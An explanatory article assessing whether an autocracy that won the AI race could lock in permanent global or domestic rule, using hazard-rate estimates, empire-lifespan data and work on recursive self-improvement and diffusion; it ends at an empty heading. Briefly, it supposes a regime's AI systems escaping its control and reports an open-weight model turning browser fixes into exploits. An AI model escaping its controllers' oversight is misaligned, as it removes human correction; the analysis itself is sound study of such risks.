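# Whether losing an AI race to an autocracy would be permanent

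## What is the claim, and who makes it?

The AI race is the competition between states, and the companies in them, to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence first. The main competitors are the United States and China. Many of those who want the United States and other democracies to win argue that if an autocracy won, nobody could ever undo the result. An autocracy is a state whose people cannot remove their rulers in free and fair elections. They say that with the best AI, such a state could disarm its rivals, stop them from catching up, and watch its own people so closely that no revolt or coup would succeed. Critics answer that rivals would keep their nuclear weapons, that technology spreads, and that autocracies tend to collapse from within.

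The dispute concerns powerful AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds leading human experts at most intellectual work and that its owner can run in very many copies. The term comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic. His definition, which he repeats in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), is stricter. It requires a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The number of copies matters because it would give a government something like a second workforce that it would not have to persuade or pay.

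No autocracy leads at present. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, found in data to about the end of 2025 that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. Observers disagree about whether the gap has since widened or narrowed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that it could reach nine months. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) cites an analyst who put it at a record low of 3 per cent on one benchmark. Either way, the claim concerns what would follow if China, or some other autocracy, overtook the United States and got to powerful AI first.

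### Where the claim enters the debate

The claim matters most in the argument over whether democracies should race at all. Critics object that racing pushes a democracy to act more like its opponent, because to protect a lead, a government has to keep research secret, draw AI companies closer to the army and the intelligence services, and put tools of surveillance and force in the hands of very few people.

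Advocates of racing concede much of this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that American laboratories should secure their secrets against Chinese theft. Amodei worries that because AI tools need so few operators, a democratic government could use them to bypass the safeguards that normally keep its army and spies from turning on its own citizens. He adds that some democracies are already letting those safeguards erode. Anthropic accepts in its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) that a close race would press companies to release models without prudent safety checks.

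They reply that a democracy that has gone too far with secrecy or surveillance still has elections, courts and a press with which to reverse course, whereas a country living under a victorious autocracy would have none of these. Aschenbrenner comes close to stating the underlying principle when he writes that he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and so prefers institutions that can correct their errors. On this view, a victorious autocracy would remove the means of correcting any mistake, so the loss itself could not be reversed.

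The reply holds only if both halves are true, and the half about repair is shakier than it looks. If a democratic government used AI to seize power, which Amodei thinks possible, its citizens would be as badly placed to undo the damage as the subjects of a foreign autocracy. It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, so "get ahead first" may become a standing argument against any regulation of the pace. Believing that defeat would be permanent makes this more likely, because no lead then looks safe enough. Some analysts doubt that slowing down would forfeit the lead, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*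 makes that case, but whether the claim justifies racing is a separate question from whether it is true.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei begins by asking readers to imagine that 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appeared somewhere in the world around 2027 and could think ten times as fast as anyone else. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser should fear from it. One of the fears is that an existing dictator might own it.

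Amodei first argues that AI could help such a dictator control people at home. Today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how cruel they are willing to be. A regime that could use machines instead would not face those limits. Amodei describes drones numerous enough to follow every citizen, and AI that reads all electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. He also expects personal AI companions to shape their users' opinions over years. An AI strategist, which he nicknames a "virtual Bismarck", could help the regime use these other tools well.

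He then argues that if one country's military controlled the geniuses and no other country had an equivalent, it would out-plan and out-invent all the others. He compares the result to a war between humans and mice. Much of the equipment for domestic repression could also be used in war. For example, a drone army that can suppress dissent in a city can also defeat another army.

Together, the two lead him to the possibility of a global totalitarian dictatorship. Foreign armies ended Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union collapsed from within. The combination makes this an argument about permanence, because a regime that no outside force could defeat and no inside force could overthrow would not end in either way.

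Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against powerful AI. He thinks free countries' other defences, such as their own drones against hostile drones and better cyberdefence against better cyberattack, would work only with comparably powerful AI behind them. Their security would then depend on the balance of power in AI, which he fears could be upset by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those systems do the same in turn. The first country to achieve this might gain a permanent lead.

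The essay argues that the outcome is possible and terrible but leaves its probability open, which is more cautious than summaries of it tend to be. Amodei writes that nothing in it is meant to convey certainty or even likelihood. On nuclear weapons, he grants that the methods he imagines may not be feasible, but argues that the stakes are too high to gamble. He usually says an AI-equipped autocracy would be very difficult to overthrow, rather than impossible, although he does refer to attempts to steal people's freedom "permanently" when he calls for an international taboo. Amodei also has an interest in the question. He recommends denying China advanced chips, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies. He does include AI companies on his list of actors to watch, which he admits is awkward.

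### Stronger and weaker versions

Aschenbrenner had gone further two years earlier. He wrote that past dictatorships were never permanent, but that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could remove basically every historical threat to a dictator's rule. Robotic soldiers and police, programmed to obey one leader, would end coups and popular rebellions. Against foreign rivals, the dictator would have billions of automated scientists compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade.

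Aschenbrenner's evidence for the military part of the claim is the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's then fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks; Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect. The example shows how lopsided a war between technological generations can be. But the coalition stopped after its victory and left Saddam Hussein in power, where he remained for another twelve years. Aschenbrenner does not draw the lesson that a winner with an overwhelming advantage can still choose what to do next. He does admit that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, and that it might leave other countries alone even if it had superintelligence.

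In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. He had in mind whichever project first built superintelligence, whether a democracy, an autocracy or a private company ran it. He treated as a separate question whether the project would then use its advantage to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

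Politicians tend not to explain how losing the race would lead to permanent defeat. In June 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he told an event held by Breitbart News, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, but he did not explain how defeat would become final. The Straits Times article that reports these remarks, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*, suggests that he was aiming them at Americans who object to data centres near their homes.

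In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent looked forward to a dialogue with Beijing on shared risks, with exchanges on how to test advanced models before release. Those plans make it hard to read his September remark, "no day after tomorrow", as a literal forecast. They do not strictly contradict it, since two rivals can cooperate while each fears losing.

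Other official language is just as urgent. The White House named its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, reasoned that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. A month can be decisive only if the race ends in something irreversible or if small leads grow into large ones.

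In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic describes an ongoing contest over who shapes the rules and norms of a world with AI, and warns that the word "race" can give the false impression of a point after which one side has conclusively won. The company still wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and it repeats Amodei's point about human enforcers. In its unfavourable scenario for 2028, Chinese companies catch up or even pull ahead, authoritarian governments shape the norms, and the best models make automated repression possible at scale. That would be a grave loss, but it falls well short of one government ruling the world. The paper and Amodei's essay therefore support quite different answers to whether a loss would be permanent, although they come from the same company and recommend much the same policy.

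### Three outcomes and seven conditions

Part of the disagreement comes from running together several things that "losing" could mean. Lock-in is a state of affairs that, once reached, is very likely to last for an extremely long time. Three outcomes need separating:

- **Global lock-in:** one regime gains lasting control over the whole world. This is Amodei's global dictatorship, and the outcome that a decisive strategic advantage would make possible.
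- **Domestic lock-in:** a regime gains lasting control over its own population while independent rivals survive. Amodei compares this to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which three great blocs fight without any of them winning. Several powers might each have powerful AI, so that none could conquer another, while their populations, who had none, could not resist their own governments.
- **A long but recoverable disadvantage:** the democracies lose markets, allies, military superiority or influence over technical standards, perhaps for decades, but keep their independence and the ability to catch up.

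People often cite evidence for one of these claims in support of another. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring against ethnic minorities. That is good reason to take domestic lock-in seriously, but it is very weak evidence that China could disarm the United States.

Global lock-in is the most demanding of the three. For an autocracy that had won the race to reach it and stay there, seven conditions would all have to hold:

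1. **The lead lasts.** The winner stays ahead long enough to turn better AI into weapons, factories and control over other states.
2. **Deterrents fail.** Threats of retaliation, above all nuclear ones, do not stop the winner from imposing its will.
3. **Rivals cannot recover.** The winner finds and stops every foreign AI programme that might restore the balance, and goes on doing so.
4. **The winner chooses to subordinate others.** It sets out to become a hegemon, a state strong enough to set the terms on which all others live.
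5. **Its people cannot revolt.** This has to include the populations it has newly brought under its control.
6. **Its elites stay loyal through successions.** No general, minister or heir breaks the regime up when a ruler weakens or dies.
7. **Its aims and AI systems stay stable.** Later rulers do not reform the regime away or ruin it by misjudgement, and the AI keeps its alignment, that is, it goes on pursuing what its controllers intend.

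If any one of them failed, global lock-in would either never happen or end. But if the regime fell because its AI systems had escaped its control, its former subjects might be no freer than before.

The more conditions the claim requires, the less likely it is to be true. Suppose, for illustration, that an autocracy has won and that each of the seven conditions then has an independent 80 per cent chance of holding. The probability that all seven hold would be 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. The chances are almost certainly not independent, though. AI good enough to find hidden submarines would probably also be good at finding hidden dissidents, and that kind of dependence raises the joint probability. But the joint probability cannot exceed that of the least likely condition, so one well-supported objection could weaken the claim more than several half-convincing ones.

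Domestic lock-in needs only the last three conditions: no successful revolt, loyal elites, and stable aims and systems. If each again has an illustrative 80 per cent chance of holding, all three would hold about half the time. The regime would also have to avoid conquest from outside, but its own nuclear weapons would help deter that, just as other states' weapons make global lock-in harder.

A regime could also lock in its rule at home without winning the race. It needs AI good enough to control its own people, which it might build a few years late or buy from someone else. Amodei himself says that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China and the autocracies that buy Chinese surveillance technology. An American victory would change that only if the democracies then used their lead against those governments. He suggests that a dominant democratic coalition could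 contain autocracies and limit their abuses.

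## How long is permanent, and how have autocracies ended?

People who say that defeat in an AI race would be permanent could mean anything from a few generations to the remaining life of the universe. The difference matters because evidence that an autocracy might last fifty years is far from enough to show that it would last a thousand.

### Lock-in, singletons and stable totalitarianism

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine whether AI could allow institutions to last for millions of years. They propose that a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction would qualify, and so would a guarantee of democratic rights that no later government was likely to remove. They worry most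 about "global value lock-in", after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. They use that term only if this lasts for at least millions of years.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines lock-in as what happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it depends on who is trying to make the change. A dictator might be able to dissolve a secret police force that his subjects could do nothing about. Ord's definition is closer to the helplessness people fear in defeat, but a definition based on probability is easier to compare with evidence.

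Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, requires a "singleton" to be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. This is a stricter standard than ordinary world government. An autocracy that had beaten every foreign army would not be a singleton if its own generals could still overthrow it. Calling the winner of an AI race a singleton therefore assumes much of what anyone claiming permanence has to prove. Bostrom writes only that even a true singleton "might be perpetually stable", if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges from emerging.

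The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours uses a looser term, "stable totalitarianism". Totalitarian regimes are autocracies that make the whole population completely subservient to the state. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* calls such a regime stable in one passage if it keeps power for "centuries or millennia", and in another if it lasts many millennia or for ever. A regime that fell after 300 years would meet only the first description.

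It is enough here to distinguish regimes that last decades, regimes that last centuries, and regimes with no foreseeable end. A regime that lasts decades can ruin two or three generations, but some people who remember life before it may live to see it fall. After centuries, nobody would have such memories, though historians would still expect the regime to fall eventually, as empires have. A regime has no foreseeable end if its chance of falling stays negligible no matter how far ahead we look. Only this third kind fits the claim that nobody could ever undo the result of losing the race, although a regime that lasted three centuries would be just as permanent for everyone alive at the time of the defeat.

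### A yearly risk of collapse

The hazard rate, h, measures these differences. It is the chance that an existing regime ends within the next year. If h is constant, the regime's chance of surviving T years is (1 − h)ᵀ.

If a regime has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year (an illustrative hazard), it will last 50 years on average. Its half-life, the time by which it has an even chance of having fallen, is ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.98, or about 34 years. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, roughly one in 600 million. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long, it would need a hazard of about 0.01 per cent a year, the solution to (1 − h)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.9. AI would have to cut the hazard by a factor of about 200.

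| Yearly hazard | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 13% | about 1 in 600 million |
| 0.5% | 138 years | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | about 6,900 years | 99% | 90% |

The hazard would also have to stay that low. It would vary from year to year, and the regime's chance of survival depends roughly on the sum of the yearly hazards. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, that sum can be only about 10.5 percentage points. A disputed succession that raised the hazard back to 2 per cent a year for five years would add about 10 points, nearly the whole allowance.

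Nobody knows what the annual hazard of an AI-equipped autocracy would be. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that AI makes no difference, leaving the hazard at 2 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it cuts the hazard to 0.01 per cent. The regime has about a 9 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, nearly all of it from the second possibility. Averaging the two hazards first, to about 1.8 per cent, would give a chance of about one in 80 million. So someone who thinks AI would probably change little may still have good reason to worry about permanence.

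### How long regimes and empires have lasted

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) introduced a dataset of 280 autocratic regimes from after the Second World War. It distinguishes the fall of a leader from the fall of a regime. When an autocratic leader loses power, someone from the same ruling group may replace him, a different group may set up a new autocracy, or elected leaders may take over. About half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another.

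The end of a regime need not be the end of autocracy. If a regime had a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, and half of such falls brought in another autocracy, the chance of a change to democracy would be only about 1 per cent a year. A world dictatorship could likewise fall to a rival faction that kept its drones, data centres and methods, and its subjects would still have no way to remove their rulers.

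China's imperial history shows the same pattern over a much longer period. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that the reigns of Chinese emperors between 221 BCE and 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years. An emperor's reign therefore had a nearly 7 per cent chance of ending each year. Dynasties lasted much longer than individual reigns, and the imperial system continued when one dynasty replaced another.

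Data on empires cover longer periods than data on modern autocracies. *The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE and lasted about 220 years on average. Their lifetimes followed an exponential distribution, so an empire that had stood for 300 years was as likely to collapse in the next year as one that had stood for 30.

*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. The mean lifetime was 298 years and the median 210, and a standard statistical test found no significant departure from the exponential pattern. The mean implies a hazard of about 0.34 per cent a year. At that rate about six of the 168 should have lasted a millennium, and at least five did, among them the Republic of Venice and the Pandyan dynasty of southern India. AI would have to cut this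 hazard by a factor of about 30, rather than 200.

Marten Scheffer and colleagues, however, found in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023) that a state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, so some states lasted for millennia. Their sample covered 324 pre-modern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. This result and the constant-hazard result differ on young states, but neither suggests that states become much safer with age. If some old empires had made themselves nearly indestructible, the hazard among the survivors should have fallen steadily as the weaker ones collapsed.

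These samples are good evidence that size, wealth and long experience of ruling have not been enough for lock-in. Ciliberti's 168 empires lasted about 50,000 years in total. If each had faced a 0.01 per cent chance of ending per year, about five would have ended in that time, but all of them did.

None of the samples includes a regime that could replace its soldiers and officials with machines, so we cannot use them to estimate the hazard for such a regime. They also include no regime without rivals. In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, Taagepera (1997) calculated that the effective number of separate polities had fallen enormously over five thousand years, but only to 15 when weighted by population. Ciliberti argues that empires did not become more secure with age partly because they had competitors, which kept adapting too. That explanation would not apply to a regime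 that had eliminated its rivals.

Waiting for better evidence would not help much. A regime with a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each year has a 90 per cent chance of surviving its first century, and one with a 0.01 per cent chance of ending each year has a 99 per cent chance. After a hundred years of unbroken rule, observers could be fairly sure that the old 2 per cent rate no longer applied, but they could barely tell whether the regime would last for centuries or had no foreseeable end.

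### What brought them down

Since the averages cannot settle the matter, the better approach is to ask what ended past regimes and whether AI would remove it. Finnveden and colleagues list four sources of instability, which they do not claim to be exhaustive:

- **Foreign intervention.** The Allies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and the Spanish, with native allies, conquered the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also force change without invading. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853, after which its government rearmed.
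- **Ageing and death.** A successor may not want what the founder wanted. AI might end human ageing, and AI systems themselves need not die. Ageing may matter less than it seems, though: an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that without it the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.
- **Technological and social change.** Agriculture favoured hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism to spread. Such changes would stop once people had invented every major technology. They might stop threatening a regime earlier, if it already had so large an advantage that no new invention could help a weak faction to overtake it.
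- **Internal revolt.** Some revolts succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside, which could not happen if loyal machines did those jobs. Others succeed against a state whose forces stay loyal, which would be implausible if the state were powerful enough.

The paper shows that past instability is not strong evidence against future stability. It also argues that AI could preserve a regime's goals without error for a very long time. But it claims only that a lasting regime is feasible, and says little about how likely one is. Its claim that an institution could last millions of years also assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. An autocracy that had just won a race would have to impose such an arrangement on countries that did not want it.

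On their account, faster thinking by machines would speed up the inventions and political upheavals that cause wars and shifts of power, so a single year could bring a great deal of turmoil. If ten years' worth of danger arrived in one, an annual risk of 2 per cent would rise to about 18 per cent. A victorious autocracy might therefore face its greatest danger in the first few years, before it had put its defences in place.

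The economist Bryan Caplan gives much more weight to succession. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he says he thinks most of the evidence suggests that totalitarian regimes were short-lived by accident rather than by nature. He admits that there are few cases, since the countries of the Soviet bloc fell together and so count as roughly one. But only crushing military defeat removed the Nazis, and Hitler brought that defeat on himself against the advice of more cautious generals. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died.

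Stalin's and Mao's successors softened the systems they inherited. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and killed far fewer people. Deng Xiaoping moved China towards markets, which in Caplan's account turned it from a totalitarian state into an authoritarian one, still a dictatorship but no longer trying to remake its people. Mikhail Gorbachev lost control of his modest reforms, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Caplan argues that new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, and rejects the usual explanation that these systems had proved unworkable. He notes that communist rule was very secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and that conditions were comparatively good when reform began.

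Caplan attributes this loss of will to contact with freer societies. Senior officials, who were the most likely to travel, could see that people there were richer and happier. A regime could protect its future leaders from such doubts by cutting itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But it would then have no foreign ideas to borrow, and would fall so far behind that other countries could eventually remove it at little risk to themselves.

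North Korea is a difficult case for this argument. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has handed power from father to son twice, beside a far richer South Korea. Caplan expected isolation to preserve a regime for a few generations, so North Korea's survival does not refute him yet, but nuclear weapons make it much harder for its neighbours to exploit its weakness. As Caplan says, his dilemma is weaker still for authoritarian regimes that are not totalitarian, because many give their citizens enough prosperity that foreign travel only mildly demoralises their officials. His classification would put China in this group, so contact with democracies may soften the Chinese government less than it softened the Soviet government.

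### A world with one power

If a single autocracy ruled the world, several of these causes would disappear together. Bostrom lists checks that normally limit the damage when one state goes bad but would not operate in a bad singleton. Competitors may overtake the state, foreign armies may intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Inventions made elsewhere may filter in, and more successful societies may inspire reform or revolution.

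Caplan's dilemma would disappear too. With no rivals to keep up with, the regime would no longer need foreign ideas and could let science and the economy stagnate. Its future leaders would also have no direct evidence that people could live better. Caplan thinks a few totalitarian blocs, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be nearly as stable, because officials who travelled would see only the same misery. But each additional country would raise the chance that one of them liberalised and made the others look bad by comparison.

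Eliminating rivals would not make a regime permanent if other dangers remained. Suppose that foreign rivals, through war, example and competition, account for nine tenths of a 2 per cent annual hazard. Without them the hazard falls to 0.2 per cent a year, which gives a half-life of about 350 years and a 13 per cent chance of lasting a thousand. That would be a calamity lasting centuries, but not a permanent one. To reach 0.01 per cent, the regime would also have to remove nearly all of the danger from its elites, its subjects and its own mistakes. World rule might even add to some of these dangers, since the regime would have more provinces that might break away and no foreign enemy to unite people against.

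Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25 per cent if it fell to one. The 250-fold gap shows how much protection he thinks rival states provide. The 25 per cent figure allows for the possibility that a world government would stay free, since he expected any such government to begin as a democracy. His reasoning implies a higher figure for one that was totalitarian from the start.

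80,000 Hours estimates that a dictator who tried to entrench his rule would have about a 5 per cent chance of success, assuming technology made it possible. The organisation says the estimate is low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. The estimate therefore does not apply to a dictator who has already overcome that resistance.

Caplan doubted that a technological breakthrough would lead to such a world. In his paper on singletons, Bostrom had argued that whoever gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use that lead to stop others from catching up. Caplan thought it highly implausible, given modern communications, that the first country to make such a breakthrough could keep its monopoly long enough to reshape world politics.

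## Would the winner's lead last?

An autocracy that won the AI race would gain little if its rivals caught up before it could use its advantage. People who expect the lead to last mostly rely on recursive self-improvement, while skeptics point to diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first developer to others.

### Could a lead grow by itself?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. But a country's lead could keep growing even if humans still help develop each new system. If better AI speeds up AI research, the country with the best AI improves it fastest, and a rival with weaker AI could fall further behind with each generation.

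Anthropic argues in its *2028* paper that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute, and that better algorithms then get more out of every chip. A country with more compute would therefore tend to find better algorithms too, which would add to its lead.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong this loop would have to be for AI progress to accelerate with no growth in staff or chips. The paper tracks algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the training compute. As efficiency rises, AI systems become more capable and contribute more to research, but further improvements can become harder to find because researchers have already made the easy ones. Progress accelerates by itself if, counting both effects, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency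 increases the flow of new improvements by more than 1 per cent. If the increase is exactly 1 per cent, efficiency grows exponentially, and if it is smaller, the growth rate falls.

The same threshold determines how the ratio between leader and follower changes when the follower retraces the leader's path six months late. Below the threshold, the leader's growth slows and the ratio shrinks towards one. At the threshold, the ratio stays constant. Above it, the ratio keeps growing, even though the follower stays only six months behind.

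A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues puts today's AI below the threshold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and find that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent to reach the threshold. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic engineers reported that the company's Claude models made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit, so each point added about 9 per cent (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, which would make the true figure lower.

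The 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the benefit was probably growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coding systems had risen a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), which measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Outsiders might also miss its start. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop with a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do for infections, and finds that improvements can start to compound before any acceleration is visible.

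The loop could also stall. Automated researchers might run short of chips for their experiments, or of good data. They might also speed up only those parts of AI development where results are easy to check, until the remaining parts held everything back. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". If software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, for example, AI can at most double that efficiency. A lead that opened in a spurt would tend to close as the leader slowed and its followers went through the same spurt. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts such friction throughout, with more repetition and waste as companies add AI researchers, and expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

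### What is a lead of six months worth?

People usually measure the gap between countries in months, but how much more capable the leader's AI is also depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every d months, a country with a lead of L months has AI that is 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival's.

| Lead | Capability doubles every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
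| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times | about 4,100 times |
| 24 months | 4 times | 64 times | about 17 million times |

If capability doubles every month, a six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as capable as its rival, the same ratio as a two-year lead when capability doubles every four months. An autocracy that was slightly ahead when progress accelerated could therefore end up much further ahead in capability, even if its lead in months stayed the same. But a rival that seemed hopelessly behind might need only six months to reach the leader's current level.

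A ratio on a benchmark is not a ratio of military power, and its size depends heavily on the choice of scale. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones, whose developers keep the trained parameters to themselves, by an average of eight ECI points, or about four months of progress. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index, which turns that gap into a ratio of about 3,000. At their figure of a 9 per cent productivity gain per point, the same gap would make researchers about twice as productive.

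### How followers catch up

The easiest way to catch up is to download the leader's work. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of its studies, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. Chinese companies now dominate the open-weight market. In July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Their popularity does not prove that they are the most capable, since most business tasks do not need the best model.

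If the leader keeps its models closed but sells access to them, rivals can train their own models on the outputs, a technique called distillation. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts with American AI providers to do this. Rivals can also hack the leading laboratory, reproduce its discoveries themselves once they know they are possible, or recruit its staff, who know which ideas failed as well as which worked. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, describes a repeated cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead with a new method and the others work out the method, copy it and close the gap.

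Catching up can take much less computing power than getting there first. Epoch AI scores the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, at 148 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August, at 150. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth as much training compute as GPT-5, although it labels its GPT-5 figure speculative.

The gap has stayed within a fairly narrow range. Epoch AI estimated the average lag of open-weight models at three months in October 2025 and four months in 2026. For hacking, it estimated a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as an Anthropic model from February. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives AISI's overall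 range as four to seven months, down from six to ten months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to the February model, but matched its general ability to an OpenAI model from December 2025. Because the tests differ, Epoch's higher hacking figure in October does not show that the gap had widened since AISI's study.

These studies count back to the date when the leader passed the follower's present level. The follower may need longer to reach the leader's present level. In June 2026, yaroslavvb calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, while the best closed model already scored 60. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 separates backward-looking from forward-looking gaps for this reason in *Have Chinese AI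 Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* scaling01 adds that the Chinese model Kimi K3 has made it less clear that the United States is ahead.

Followers can still do harm when they are several months behind. Epoch AI reported in late October 2026 that GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A victorious autocracy would likewise face rivals whose AI was worse than its own but still good enough to do damage.

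### Who has the chips?

The United States leads China by far more in compute than in models. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, writes in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American firms control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 per cent. Anthropic cites an analysis that expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. It also cites a study that estimates an eleven-fold American advantage over China's AI sector if Washington tightens its restrictions. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

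Anthropic believes the United States could turn this advantage into the lead of 12 to 24 months that the company hopes for, so that China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. That would require Washington to stop chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, and distillation. Policy has not moved consistently in that direction. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

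If China overtook the United States with a tenth of the world's compute, its lead might not last. It would have to rest on better algorithms, which rivals could copy or rediscover and run on far more chips. China also might not get the full benefit of its discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that many algorithmic advances help mainly at large scale. In the extreme case they model, better algorithms stop helping until the developer gets more training compute.

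A lead would be harder to close if the autocracy had also solved its chip problem. Anthropic thinks that is unlikely soon, because China cannot make the most advanced chips or large quantities of the fast memory that AI needs. But chips may not always be the scarcest input. China has abundant cheap energy, whereas local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes a sceptic of decisive strategic advantage who warns that China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck.

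### From better models to national power

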